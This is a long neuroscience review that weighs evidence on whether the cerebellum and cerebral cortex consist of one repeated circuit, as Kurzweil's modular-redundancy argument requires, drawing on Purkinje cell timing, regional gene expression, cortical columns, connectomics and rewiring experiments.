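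The best-known account of that mechanism is the Marr–Albus–Ito theory. David Marr published it in 1969, James Albus revised it two years later, and Masao Ito developed it over the following decades. According to D'Angelo's *Challenging Marr's theory of the cerebellum*, the theory started from the number of cells of each type, the number of connections between them, and which connections are excitatory and which are inhibitory.

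In the theory, granule cells first make similar situations easier to tell apart. Suppose two situations each activate half of the mossy fibres, and 80% of the fibres active in one are also active in the other. If each granule cell has four randomly chosen inputs and fires only when all four are active, about 6% of granule cells (0.5⁴) fire in each situation. Of the cells that fire in the first situation, only 41% (0.8⁴) also fire in the second, so the overlap is roughly halved. This requires a great many granule cells.

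Each Purkinje cell then adds up its granule cell inputs, each multiplied by the strength of its synapse. In Albus's version, the climbing fibre changes those strengths by a simple rule:

w_i(next) = w_i − η · c · x_i

Here w_i is the strength of the synapse from parallel fibre i, x_i is that fibre's recent activity, c is 1 if the climbing fibre has just fired and 0 otherwise, and η is a small number that sets the learning speed. Marr had expected the climbing fibre to strengthen these synapses instead.

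The theory does not mention eyes, limbs or words, so it fits Kurzweil's view that patches of cerebellum differ only in their external connections and in what they have learned. In terms of his basis functions, granule cells supply the fixed functions and Purkinje synapses supply the weights.

Yamazaki and Nagao's model of the eye reflex, which reused a circuit designed for eyelid conditioning, gives this idea some support. They assumed that climbing fibres teach a Purkinje cell the whole shape of a movement over time, and treated a single well-timed pause as a special case. The model had 102,400 granule cells and 16 Purkinje cells, and over 300 cycles of a moving scene the variation in its eye command grew by 57%. When they tested the trained model at other speeds of oscillation, it had improved less than at the training speed, as animals do. The result makes a single mechanism plausible,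 but a simulation can't show that the brain uses only one.

D'Angelo lists many findings that the theory did not predict. Synapses between mossy fibres and granule cells also change with experience, and the timing of a granule cell's first spike carries at least half of the information that crosses them. Natural stimuli tend to activate spots directly above the active granule cells, rather than the long rows of Purkinje cells that parallel fibres should activate. These findings make the shared computation more complicated, but they don't contradict the modular claim, because none of them shows that one region performs a different computation from another.

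### Timing inside the Purkinje cell

A more awkward finding concerns the timing of the learned blink. Most models attribute this timing to the granule layer, where different cells become active at different moments after the tone begins. *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues, 2014) tested this by bypassing that layer in ferrets. The experiment replaced the tone with electrical stimulation of the parallel fibres, which carried no pattern that could indicate how much time had passed, and recorded from single Purkinje cells.

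The cells still learned to pause at the right moment. According to the summary in *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements*, their firing was lowest about 75 ms before the expected climbing fibre signal, whichever interval the researchers had used in training.

The stimulation also reached stellate and basket cells, which might have timed the pause. To test this, the researchers stimulated parallel fibres that did not contact the recorded cell. This strongly inhibited the cell, presumably through those interneurons. *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* reports that a drug dose large enough to block this inhibition left the learned pause in place.

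Another result is hard to explain if the network produces the timing. After training, Johansson and colleagues used stimulation that lasted from 17.5 to 800 ms, at 100 to 400 pulses a second, and the pause did not change. In most network models, the pause depends on input that continues until the pause is due. Ricci, Kim and Johansson add in *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning* (2023) that trained animals blink on time after hearing less than 20 ms of the tone.

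Later work has looked for the mechanism inside the cell. Blocking mGlu7, a receptor that starts a chain of chemical reactions, disrupts the pause, but blocking the fast receptors that normally carry excitation does not. *Kir3 channel blockade in the cerebellar cortex* reports that the learned responses also weaken when a drug blocks Kir3, a type of potassium channel that quietens neurons. *Learned response sequences in cerebellar Purkinje cells* (Jirenhed, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2017) found that a single cell can learn a sequence of at least two timed responses.

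If the cell keeps time itself, the successful simulations of eyelid conditioning reproduced the right behaviour for the wrong reason. At least three kinds of model can produce a well-timed pause:

- In the model of Yamazaki and Tanaka and its successors, the clock is the feedback between Golgi cells and granule cells.
- Barri, Wiechert and colleagues (2022), in *Synaptic basis of a sub-second representation of time*, left out that feedback in most of their simulations. Their synapses between mossy fibres and granule cells weaken with use at different rates, so the granule cells' responses to a steady tone fade at different speeds. The model learned delays from 25 to 700 ms, and lost the ability when the researchers removed these changes in the synapses.
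- Ricci and colleagues put the clock in the Purkinje cell. The tone releases a batch of abstract "recorder units", whose state advances with time until the climbing fibre fires and stores them. On later trials, each stored unit inhibits the cell at the moment it recorded. In a simulation with a 200 ms delay, the cell first produced a learned pause on trial 124.

An ordinary training session can't show which of these mechanisms an animal uses. Comparing when the models and animals fail to learn doesn't settle the question either. Animals learn poorly or not at all when the delay is below about 100 ms, yet Barri's model learned at 25 ms. Ricci's model has the correct limit only because it was programmed to discard shorter intervals.

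Unusual tests are more informative. Ricci and colleagues predict that if the stimulation replacing the tone comes in two bursts separated by a silence, the cell will learn the interval from the first burst. If the climbing fibre signal comes twice, they predict that the cell will learn the interval to the first signal. They say established models predict otherwise, and they know of no experiment that has tested either prediction.

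The choice of mechanism hardly matters if the goal is a machine that blinks on time, but a wrong mechanism that works in that task may fail when the circuit is repeated and given harder ones. A wrong mechanism might also explain some known failures, such as the Texas model's weakness at long delays, although changing the wiring between Golgi cells improved its performance there too.

The ferret experiment shows that a Purkinje cell can time a response without help from the granule layer, but in an intact animal both might contribute. The ferrets were decerebrate, meaning that surgeons had disconnected the forebrain, and electrical pulses activate many fibres at once in a way that a tone would not. The experiment therefore does not settle how an intact animal times its responses.

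The modular claim can accommodate this, because a clock inside a cell can be repeated along with the cell, but the module then needs more memory than a list of synaptic strengths. *A model for time interval learning in the Purkinje cell* (Majoral, Zemmar and Vicente, 2020) proposes a clock based on calcium released inside the dendrites, and suggests that each of a cell's roughly 100,000 synapses could learn its own interval. The K computer model has about 85 million Purkinje cells, so giving each of them that many clocks would require 8.5 trillion stored intervals, more than the model's total number of synapses.

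### Wiring that departs from chance

The large simulations connect cells at random within limits set by distance and direction. Marr and Albus also assumed that granule cells sample mossy fibres at random, which should make the cells as different from one another as possible. *Structured cerebellar connectivity supports resilient pattern separation* (Nguyen, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) checked this assumption against connections reconstructed from electron microscope images of cerebellar tissue.

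If two neighbouring granule cells each took four inputs at random from the same 40 mossy fibres (a number chosen for illustration), they would share two or more inputs in about 4% of cases. In the reconstruction, granule cells shared inputs more often than realistic random models predicted, and some mossy fibres reached far more granule cells than others. Nguyen and colleagues also found selective wiring in the output layer, between granule cells and Purkinje cells.

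Granule cells that share inputs send partly redundant signals. In the researchers' simulations, this redundancy made the circuit more resistant to noise and only slightly reduced its capacity to represent different patterns. If one granule cell fails to respond, another with similar inputs may still respond.

Part of the pattern may be innate. According to the editorial *Cerebellar computations across the lifespan*, Han and colleagues divided mossy fibre endings in an adult mouse into two groups by whether they contained a particular protein, and found that individual granule cells preferentially received certain classes of input. The editorial takes this as a sign of a developmental plan. It is less clear whether the wiring of the output layer is innate. Many parallel fibres pass within reach of a Purkinje cell without forming a synapse. *Random innervation of cerebellar Purkinje cells*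 treats the resulting pattern as random, and as useful because it lets neighbouring cells learn different things.

A modeller can deal with all of this by changing the connection rules so that the program no longer chooses each input independently. The same new rules could apply in every tile. So far the benefit of the real wiring has appeared only in simulations, and nobody has rewired an animal's granule cells to see whether its movements suffer.

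### Stripes, zones and gene expression

Differences between regions are a greater problem, because Kurzweil's argument requires the repeats to differ only through chance and learning. Purkinje cells look much alike under a microscope across the cerebellum, but an antibody against the enzyme zebrin, also called aldolase C, stains some of them strongly and others hardly at all, in stripes that run from front to back. Random variation would not produce these stripes, because they appear in much the same places in every mouse. Many other mammals and birds have similar ones.

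The stripes differ in firing rate as well as chemistry. In 2014 Haibo Zhou, Martijn Schonewille and colleagues recorded from awake, resting mice and found that Purkinje cells with little zebrin fired about 90 times a second, compared with about 60 for cells with a lot of it. The difference persisted when the researchers altered the cells' synaptic input, so it comes at least partly from the cells themselves.

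Chris De Zeeuw built a theory on this contrast in 2021. Purkinje cells in "downbound" zones, most of which are poor in zebrin, start with a high firing rate and learn mainly by firing less. Those in "upbound" zones, most of which are rich in zebrin, start with a lower rate and learn mainly by firing more. Eyelid conditioning depends on downbound zones, and the part of the cerebellum that adjusts eye reflexes is largely upbound. This division does not fit neatly with Yamazaki and Nagao's unified model, in which Purkinje cells learned the eye reflex mostly by lowering their minimum firing rate, from 83 to 27 spikes a second. Yamazaki and Nagao report a similar change in animal recordings, so the two types of zone may be less distinct than their names suggest.

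Connections vary with position too. In *Stereotyped spatial patterns of functional synaptic connectivity in the cerebellar cortex*, Valera, Binda and colleagues (2016) used mice in which certain groups of Purkinje cells glowed green, to find the same zones in each animal. They stimulated granule cells with light and recorded the responses of Purkinje cells, Golgi cells and interneurons. Each type of connection had its own pattern of granule cell inputs, which depended on the receiving cell's position and recurred from mouse to mouse.

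In 2021 Velina Kozareva, Evan Macosko and colleagues measured which genes were active in individual cells from each lobule of the mouse cerebellum. Purkinje cells varied considerably by region, most of all towards the back. The interneurons of the outer layer fell into two types that differed in excitability and in how strongly they coupled electrically to their neighbours. These types did not match the traditional division into stellate and basket cells. Gene-expression data alone can't show which of these differences affect what the circuit computes.

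There is some behavioural evidence on the difference between zebrin-rich and zebrin-poor cells. Bin Wu, Schonewille and colleagues studied mice without TRPC3, an ion channel that helps keep the firing rate high in zebrin-poor cells. In their 2019 experiments, these mice learned eyelid conditioning poorly but adjusted their eye reflexes normally. This shows that losing the same channel can impair the work of one region and spare that of another. It doesn't prove that the cerebellum needs two kinds of Purkinje cell, since a uniform cerebellum might manage both tasks with some third kind.

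The strict modular claim fails for the cerebellum because the repeated circuits differ in innate ways that recur across animals. These differences are compatible with a weaker claim, that the cerebellum consists of a few variants of one circuit arranged according to a map. The genome could easily encode this map, as it could a rough map of the connections between brain regions, but modellers would have to survey the whole cerebellum to obtain it before scaling anything up.

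### Human Purkinje cells

Most of what researchers know about the module comes from rodents, cats, rabbits and ferrets. Silas Busch and Christian Hansel reported in 2023 that nearly all human Purkinje cells have more than one main dendrite growing from the cell body, an arrangement that is much less common in mice. About a quarter of the mouse cells with several main dendrites received more than one climbing fibre, whereas the textbook circuit has only one for each Purkinje cell. Separate main dendrites of such a mouse cell could also respond differently when the researchers stimulated the animal's senses.

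If that is also common in people, a human Purkinje cell may have two or more teachers, each training its own part of the cell. The Albus rule would then need a separate error signal for each branch:

w_i(next) = w_i − η · c_b(i) · x_i

where b(i) is the branch on which synapse i lies. A model built from point neurons could include this only by treating the cell as several smaller units.

Human Purkinje cells are also much larger than those of mice. Stefano Masoli, Egidio D'Angelo and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the human cells have about 7.5 times as many dendritic spines, the small bumps that receive most parallel fibre input. In their computer models, the human dendrites could distinguish about 6.5 times as many input patterns.

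Even with these differences, a human cerebellum could still repeat one circuit throughout, since every patch could have the larger cell. But the differences undermine the plan to build a human cerebellum by adding copies of a mouse circuit. How much the differences affect human movement or thought is unknown.

### A connection missing from the diagram

A simpler omission from the early Texas simulations is the feedback from Purkinje cells to interneurons. *Feedback inhibition underlies new computational functions of cerebellar interneurons* describes recordings from interneurons in slices of cerebellum from mice bred so that their Purkinje cells fired in response to light. Shining light on the Purkinje cells inhibited 16% of the 371 interneurons tested in the inner third of the outermost layer, but had no effect on the 35 tested further out.

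Each affected interneuron received input from only one or two Purkinje cells, usually within 200 micrometres. Because the interneuron inhibits other Purkinje cells, one Purkinje cell can release its neighbours from inhibition. Simulations suggest that this makes learning more efficient, but the team did not test whether a living animal learns more slowly when the connection is removed.

The connection supports uniformity, adding one more rule to the standard module. Most of the recordings came from the middle of the cerebellum, but the researchers also tested 34 interneurons towards the sides and found the connection in eight of them, a similar proportion. Some earlier models left it out, but the one by Yamaura and colleagues gave each Purkinje cell a 5% chance of inhibiting basket cells within a small area around it.

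### The modeller's reply

A modeller can answer most of these objections by building a better module. De Schepper, Geminiani and colleagues reconstructed a block of mouse cerebellar cortex measuring 300 by 295 by 200 micrometres in *Model simulations unveil the structure-function-dynamics relationship of the cerebellar cortical microcircuit* (2022). The model contains 29,230 neurons, 1.5 million chemical synapses and 2,100 electrical junctions, through which current passes directly from one cell to another. The neurons are multi-compartment models with realistic branches and many kinds of ion channel.

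The program first placed the cells at measured densities. It then connected them by rules that took account of their shapes, such as whether an axon passed close enough to a dendrite. In the resulting network, each granule cell received four excitatory inputs from different mossy fibres, and each Golgi cell was inhibited by 16 others. Purkinje cells received about 1,500 parallel fibre synapses. They would have received about ten times as many if the edge of the block had not cut the fibres short.

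The resting activity was more realistic than in Yamaura's K computer model, where Golgi cells fired far too slowly. Here they fired 19 times a second, within the range recorded in rodents. However, De Schepper and colleagues partly fitted these rates. Nobody had measured how many synapses one Golgi cell makes on another, so they adjusted the number until the network fired at the right rate, which took about 160 per pair.

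Results that the modellers did not tune for are stronger evidence. When they sent a short burst down four neighbouring mossy fibres, it reached 3,423 of the 24,491 granule cells, most of them through a single dendrite. Activity then spread upwards from the most strongly excited cluster to a spot of Purkinje cells above. In this case, more accurate geometry and cells explained a finding that D'Angelo, who also worked on this model, had cited against Marr's simpler theory.

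The reconstruction shows that a modeller can add detail to the module and still repeat it, but filling a human cerebellum would take about 2.4 million blocks with this many neurons. A model with many fitted parameters can also match recordings for the wrong reason, as the timing models may have done. De Schepper and colleagues tested their block on patterns of firing but did not connect it to a task, so we don't yet know whether the added detail improves learning.

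Repeating the block would not reproduce the stripes either. The modeller would need different versions of the block for different zones, and data on where each version belongs. For a human cerebellum, those data would have to come from human tissue.

### How much of a brain a cerebellum is

Yamaura and colleagues remark that, because the cerebellum holds 80% of the brain's neurons, simulating one of human size would accomplish 80% of a human-scale brain simulation. This is true only if progress is measured in neurons. Their model has 5.4 trillion synapses, about 5% of the 100 trillion usually given for the brain. An earlier model of the cerebral cortex on the same computer had only 1.5 billion neurons, a fraction of the cerebellar total, but 16.8 trillion synapses. The comparison somewhat understates the cerebellum's synapse count, because the Purkinje cells in Yamaura's model have far too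 few inputs.

People born without a cerebellum provide a more direct test. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had sought help for dizziness and nausea. A brain scan showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had not spoken intelligibly until she was six or walked unaided until she was seven. As an adult she was unsteady and slurred her speech, but she could walk, hold a conversation and look after herself, and she had married and had a daughter.

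Such cases don't show that the cerebellum is unimportant. The neuroscientist Mitchell Glickstein reviewed earlier cases in 1994 and rejected the popular claim that people can lack a cerebellum and still move normally. A brain that develops without a cerebellum may also compensate in ways that an adult brain could not after losing one. Still, this woman lacked the region that normally holds four-fifths of a person's neurons, yet she had most of the abilities that people usually mean by human-level intelligence. Conversely, even a perfect simulation of a cerebellum, with nothing attached to it, would have no goals and nothing to communicate.

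Success with the cerebellum would therefore give researchers mainly a method for studying the rest of the brain. They could measure a region's cell types, work out its connection rules, map its variants and test the result against behaviour. These steps are unusually easy in the cerebellum because it has short connections, a single type of output cell and a separate climbing fibre signal, yet researchers still disagree about where it keeps time.

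## Whether the cortex is one circuit repeated

The modular-redundancy argument depends more on the cerebral cortex than on the cerebellum, because a machine with human abilities would need whatever the cortex contributes to sight, planning and speech. The cortex looks less regular than the cerebellum. Anatomists divide it into areas that differ in the thickness of their layers and the size and packing of their cells. The review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives 10 to 15 areas for mammals with small brains and perhaps 200 for humans.

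Supporters of a uniform cortex regard these areas as versions of one circuit. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "uniform", which can mean any of three things:

- The same parts: every area has the same types of cell in the same layers.
- The same wiring rules: cells of given types connect with the same probabilities and strengths everywhere, and their synapses change in the same way.
- The same computation: every area performs the same operation on whatever input it receives.

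An amplifier and an oscillator can use the same electronic components, so having the same parts doesn't guarantee the same wiring. Different circuits can also do the same job. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a small circuit that drives stomach muscles in crustaceans. More than 400,000 versions produced realistic rhythms, although the properties of their cells and synapses differed widely from one version to another.

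The modular-redundancy argument requires the wiring rules to be the same across the cortex. A modeller who copies a circuit copies its rules for connecting and learning, and leaves the rest to chance and training. If frontal cortex follows different rules from visual cortex, copies of a visual circuit may never learn to do what frontal cortex does. The areas must also contain the same types of cell, because a rule linking two types can't apply in an area that lacks one of them. Whether the areas perform the same computation matters to anyone who wants to replace the neurons with a program, as Kurzweil does with his pattern recogniser.

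### Mountcastle's columns

*The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) describes how Vernon Mountcastle, in the 1950s, lowered fine electrodes into the touch area of a cat's cortex and recorded from one neuron after another. When the electrode went straight down, most of the neurons along its path responded to the same spot on the body and the same kind of stimulus, such as bending hairs or rotating a joint. When it went in at 45 degrees, the spot shifted gradually. Mountcastle inferred that neurons with shared preferences formed vertical columns no more than half a millimetre wide.

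Most anatomists at the time thought of the cortex in horizontal layers, and Mountcastle's idea met so much scepticism that his co-workers asked him to leave their names off the paper. When he and the neuroanatomist Tom Powell later recorded from macaques, the preferred kind of stimulus changed about every 500 micrometres, but they found no matching borders in the tissue.

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel then found columns in the visual cortex. In an orientation column, neurons above and below one another prefer edges at the same tilt. Many animals also have ocular dominance columns, whose neurons respond more strongly to one eye than the other. Da Costa and Martin (2010) cite estimates that, in the cat, an ocular dominance column is 0.5 mm wide and an orientation column is 0.1 mm wide, so the width of a column depends on which property the experimenter measures.

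Horton and Adams (2005), in *The cortical column: a structure without a function*, reviewed fifty years of this research and reached the "disappointing realization that the column may have no function". Their most persuasive evidence comes from animals that manage without columns. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined lacked ocular dominance columns, and some others had them in only part of the primary visual cortex, with no apparent harm to their sight. Rats and squirrels have neurons highly selective for orientation but no orientation columns. Cats and raccoons have whiskers but lack barrels, the clusters of cells that each represent one whisker in a mouse. Guinea pigs have barrels but don't sweep their whiskers to feel things.

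Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, add that better methods have not solved the problem of the missing borders. Mountcastle tried to solve it in the 1970s by proposing the thinner minicolumn, whose neurons connect more strongly up and down than sideways. But in data from the cat's visual cortex, 90% of the synapses lie more than 100 micrometres from the minicolumn, several times its radius. Some maps in the auditory cortex also occupy only certain layers, so they can't consist of columns that run through all six. Haueis and Margulies conclude that the column concept has persistently failed at its central purpose of identifying a building block of the cortex.

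This evidence weakens the idea that the cortex is built from modules with edges, but it does less damage to the modular-redundancy argument. The square tiles in the cerebellum simulation run on the K computer didn't match borders in real tissue either, yet the circuit inside them does recur. A modeller needs rules that hold from place to place, whether or not the tissue divides into units.

### Neurons under a patch of surface

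In *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex*, Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980) measured how uniform the cortex is by counting every neuron in a strip 30 micrometres wide and 25 micrometres thick. The strip ran from the surface of the cortex to the white matter, the layer of fibres beneath it. They did this in six areas of the cortex in five species.

| Species | Motor | Frontal | Primary visual |
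|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 109 | 111 | 112 |
| Rat | 108 | 104 | 108 |
| Cat | 104 | 108 | 110 |
| Macaque | 110 | 112 | 268 |
| Human | 102 | 103 | 259 |

Rockel and colleagues counted about 110 neurons in each strip of cortex, except in the primary visual cortex of primates, which had about 2.5 times as many. They concluded that evolution enlarged the cortex by adding more of the same unit side by side, and that areas do different jobs because they have different connections. Their count is close to the 100 neurons that Kurzweil put in a module, but they chose the width of the strip, so a strip twice as wide would have contained twice as many. They warned that the strip was not necessarily the simplest anatomical unit.

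Later studies disagreed about the 1980 result. *The basic nonuniformity of the cerebral cortex* (Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues, 2008) found that the number of neurons under a square millimetre of cortex varied threefold across nine primate species and a tree shrew. *Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited* (Carlo and Stevens, 2013) repeated the 1980 experiments with modern counting methods and confirmed the result. *The elephant brain in numbers* reported a wider range than the 2008 paper, with averages of 122,998 neurons per square millimetre in the squirrel monkey, 80,064 in humans and 10,752 in the elephant.

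The studies' results for humans are closer than these numbers suggest. Rockel's counts in the five human areas outside the visual cortex average 104 neurons, or 139,000 per square millimetre of prepared tissue. Rockel and colleagues found that human tissue shrinks by 18% in each direction during preparation. Correcting for this gives about 93,000 per square millimetre of fresh cortex, within a fifth of the later human average. The large disagreements are about other species, and arise partly because Rockel sampled a few small sites, whereas Herculano-Houzel's method averages over the whole cortical sheet.

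Broader sampling also reveals differences within a single brain. Rockel and colleagues sampled six sites in each species. *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex* uses 141 samples from a baboon and describes a gradient, with more neurons under a given area of surface towards the back of the brain. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* divides human grey matter into two zones with different distributions of neurons.

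The neuron count varies across the cortex, but this doesn't refute the claim that the wiring is constant, just as a constant count would not have established it. Kurzweil could treat the number of neurons per square millimetre as one more setting for each area, though a model with 110 neurons in every strip would lack most of the neurons in the human primary visual cortex.

### The same cell types in different proportions

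Neuron counts don't distinguish inhibitory neurons from pyramidal cells, which have different functions. In 2014 Gary Marcus, who had reviewed Kurzweil's book, and his coauthors Adam Marblestone and Tom Dean argued that differences between cortical areas matter more than the six layers they share. Their *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014) collected the evidence available at the time. In the primary visual cortex, about 75% of neurons of the main inhibitory types contain the protein parvalbumin. In the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, the largest group contains a different protein, calretinin, and makes up about 45%. Pyramidal cells in the prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many dendritic spines as those in the primary visual cortex. Part of the motor cortex has hardly any layer 4.

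Researchers can now sort neurons by which genes are active in each cell. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic, Hongkui Zeng and colleagues compared 23,822 cells from two distant areas of the mouse cortex, one visual and one that helps plan movement, and identified 133 types. Nearly all the inhibitory types occurred in both areas, but most excitatory types occurred in only one.

Whether the human cortex looks like one repeated circuit depends on how finely researchers divide its cells. Nikolas Jorstad, Trygve Bakken and colleagues surveyed eight cortical areas in 2023 and found the same 24 broad classes of cell in all of them, but the proportions of the excitatory classes varied considerably. The primary visual cortex was the most unusual area, with an enlarged layer 4, a different ratio of excitatory to inhibitory neurons and some specialised inhibitory neurons of its own.

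The claim that the cortex has the same parts throughout is therefore right for broad classes of cell and wrong for the finest types, especially the excitatory neurons that carry signals from one area to another. Experience produces only some of these differences. In 2024 Xiaoyin Chen, Anthony Zador and colleagues measured the activity of 104 genes in more than four million cortical neurons from mice. The mix of cell types in a patch was a good guide to which area it came from. In mice whose eyes the researchers had removed soon after birth, the mix in the visual areas became more like that of neighbouring areas. The mix still differed from that in the rest of the cortex, so input from the eyes increased differences that had another source.

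### A standard wiring diagram

Rodney Douglas, Kevan Martin and David Whitteridge proposed the canonical microcircuit in 1989. They recorded from inside neurons in the cat's visual cortex while stimulating the incoming fibres with a brief electrical pulse. The neurons responded with a short burst of excitation followed by much longer inhibition. The researchers could explain this with only three populations of neurons: pyramidal cells in the upper layers, pyramidal cells in the deep layers, and inhibitory cells connected to both. Most of a neuron's excitation came from other cortical neurons, and only a small part came from the thalamus.

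A simplified version with a single population shows what this feedback can do. Let r be the population's activity, I the input from the thalamus, and a the share of its own activity that the population gets back as excitation once inhibition has been subtracted. With a time constant τ, the activity follows

τ · dr/dt = −r + a · r + I

When the activity settles, r = I ÷ (1 − a). If a is 0.5, the circuit doubles its input, and if a is 0.9, it multiplies the input by ten. At a = 1 the activity would grow without limit, so inhibition has to keep a below 1. The feedback also makes activity last longer, because the effective time constant becomes τ ÷ (1 − a). If τ is 20 ms, the effective time constant is 40 ms when a is 0.5 and one second when a is 0.98.

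Haueis and Margulies point out that the canonical microcircuit avoids two of the column's main problems, because it has no borders and doesn't require neighbouring neurons to share preferences. They consider it an open question whether the circuit is the same in all mammals.

Marcus and colleagues list differences in local wiring between cortical areas as evidence against a single set of rules. In the motor cortex, the dominant local path runs down from layer 2 to layer 5. In the primary sensory areas, prominent paths run upwards, from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3 and from layer 5 to layer 2. Neurons in the frontal cortex are much more likely to excite one another than those in the primary sensory cortex. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex weaken briefly when a neuron fires repeatedly, but some in the frontal cortex become stronger.

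Part of this evidence fits an adjustable standard circuit. In the equation above, raising a from 0.5 to 0.98 turns a circuit that responds to brief events into one that retains them for a second. Stronger mutual excitation in the frontal cortex would have that effect. Marcus and colleagues themselves note that activity lasts longer after a stimulus in frontal areas than in sensory ones. The same circuit with different settings could therefore support both vision and short-term memory. The reversed paths in the motor cortex are harder to explain as a change of setting. Where the settings or paths are innate, the modeller must survey them area by area, as with the zones of the cerebellum.

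### Wiring traced synapse by synapse

Until recently, researchers had to infer most wiring rules from small samples of connected cells. MICrONS, an American project that published its main results in April 2025, mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Its researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then sliced the tissue and photographed it with electron microscopes. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses, and covers parts of the primary visual cortex and three neighbouring visual areas.

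Zhuokun Ding, Andreas Tolias and colleagues used the map to look for a wiring rule and found that neurons that respond to similar features of a scene are more likely to connect, even after allowing for how close their branches come. The rule held within and between both layers and areas. Artificial networks that the researchers trained on a simple classification task developed a similar pattern. Disrupting connections between similar units impaired these networks more than disrupting random connections.

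This is the best direct evidence for shared wiring rules, and it also supports Kurzweil in another way, because if training produces the same pattern in an artificial network, a modeller may not need to build it in. The inhibitory wiring looks more specific. In a census of about 1,350 neurons from the same volume, Casey Schneider-Mizell, Forrest Collman and colleagues found that many inhibitory neurons target particular types of excitatory neuron. Marissa Weis, Alexander Ecker and colleagues compared the shapes of more than 30,000 excitatory neurons and found some differences between areas. These were clearest in layer 4, where more cells in the primary visual cortex lacked a tuft of branches at the top.

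All of this comes from one mouse, and the areas in the volume are adjacent and all handle vision. Their similarity doesn't show whether frontal or motor cortex follows the same rules. Equally detailed maps of those areas would be a much harder test of the modular-redundancy argument.

Human cortex appears to be wired differently from mouse cortex, not just built from more copies of the same circuit. In 2022 Sahil Loomba, Moritz Helmstaedter and colleagues compared electron microscope reconstructions from mice, macaques and people. The proportion of neurons that were inhibitory was about 2.5 times as high in people as in mice, but pyramidal cells did not receive correspondingly more inhibition. Instead, the human samples had a much larger network of inhibitory neurons that inhibit one another.

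Yangfan Peng, Jörg Geiger and colleagues found another difference in 2024 by recording from groups of pyramidal cells in surgically removed human tissue. In rodents, two pyramidal cells often excite each other. In layers 2 and 3 of the human temporal cortex, such pairs were no more common than expected by chance, and signals mostly ran in one direction without looping back. In the researchers' models, this arrangement let the network produce a greater variety of activity patterns.

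These results rule out enlarging a mouse circuit to make a human cortex, but Kurzweil could still start with a human circuit. Researchers can't tell from most of the available tissue whether that circuit would serve for the whole human cortex. Surgeons who treat epilepsy often remove part of the temporal lobe, so researchers know the local wiring there better than in areas surgeons leave alone.

### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

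The most famous evidence for a common circuit comes from changing the input to a cortical area during development. In newborn ferrets, Mriganka Sur's group destroyed the pathway that carries sound signals to the auditory thalamus and some of the usual targets of fibres from the eyes. These fibres then grew into the auditory thalamus, which relayed their signals to the primary auditory cortex.

In 2000 Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Sur reported that neurons in this rewired auditory cortex responded most strongly to edges at particular angles. Neurons that responded to similar angles formed a map like the one in the visual cortex, but less orderly. In the same year Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether the animals used these signals to see. They rewired one hemisphere and used the normal one to train the ferrets to go to one place for a light and another for a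 sound. When they then showed a light where only the rewired hemisphere could detect it, the ferrets went to the place for light. The ferrets could also tell striped patterns apart through the rewired pathway, but their vision was less sharp than normal.

Marcus and colleagues accept these results but doubt that they prove much about the rest of the cortex. Both areas are primary sensory areas and may share a pattern recogniser that the frontal cortex lacks. The rewired cortex kept some of its original properties, and its anatomy changed only partly. The surgeons also relied on chemical signals that guide growing fibres in both sensory systems. By 2014 nobody had reported successfully routing visual input to a very different area, such as the prefrontal cortex.

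In 2011 Marina Bedny, Rebecca Saxe and colleagues found that parts of the visual cortex in people blind from birth responded to spoken language, and responded more to sentences than to lists of unrelated words. Leonardo Cohen and colleagues had shown in 1997 that magnetic pulses over the visual cortex can make people who lost their sight early misread Braille. An area that normally handles vision can therefore contribute to a quite different task, although neither experiment shows that it does the task as well as the usual areas would.

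Innate signals still determine much of the cortex's layout. In 2001 Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove added a second source of a growth factor, FGF8, at the back of the developing cortex in mouse embryos, and some of the mice grew part of a second barrel field. A single chemical can help to place whole areas, which fits Kurzweil's view that a small genome uses compact instructions. But a uniform sheet of cortex with the right inputs would lack part of the layout that embryos set up before any relevant experience.

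### One computation or many

Marcus and colleagues propose that the cortex performs many elementary operations, which evolution combined in different ways, rather like the instructions of a microprocessor. Their list, which they admit is partly guesswork, assigns the detection of visual patterns to sensory areas, working memory to the prefrontal cortex, and the ordering of events in time to language and motor areas. They suggest that the cortex could still look uniform if development laid out the same layers and branches everywhere, then used molecular labels to adjust the final connections in each area.

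Marcus and colleagues give the example of variable binding, the temporary attachment of an item to a role. To understand "the dog chased the cat", a brain has to represent which animal did the chasing, because "the cat chased the dog" contains the same dog, cat and chase. One proposal represents roles and items as lists of numbers and multiplies them. In a very small version, if the subject role is (1, −1, 1, −1) and "dog" is (1, 1, −1, −1), multiplying them entry by entry gives (1, −1, −1, 1), which stands for "dog as subject". Multiplying this by the subject list again returns "dog". The same connections would work for "cat" or for a word the brain had just learned. Marcus and colleagues say it is unclear whether the brain has the precise wiring this would require.

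They argued that forty years of research had produced no agreement on what the single computation might be, and little evidence that a uniform architecture could handle language. There is still no agreement, but language models have since undermined the claim about language. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, passes text through 96 layers of nearly the same design, and later models of a similar kind handle language far better. A repeated module can evidently learn to keep track of who chased whom, which removes one reason for thinking the cortex must contain many different circuits.

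One standard circuit could also perform many operations at once. In the theory of liquid state machines, which Marcus and colleagues discuss, a randomly wired network turns its input into many different signals, and learning adjusts only how strongly each signal contributes to the output. The same network can then serve several outputs that compute different things, much as Kurzweil's basis functions do in the cerebellum. Whether this counts as one computation or many is partly a choice of words. No one has shown that a single network and learning rule are enough for every cortical area, which matters more to a modeller.

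### Hawkins's Thousand Brains theory

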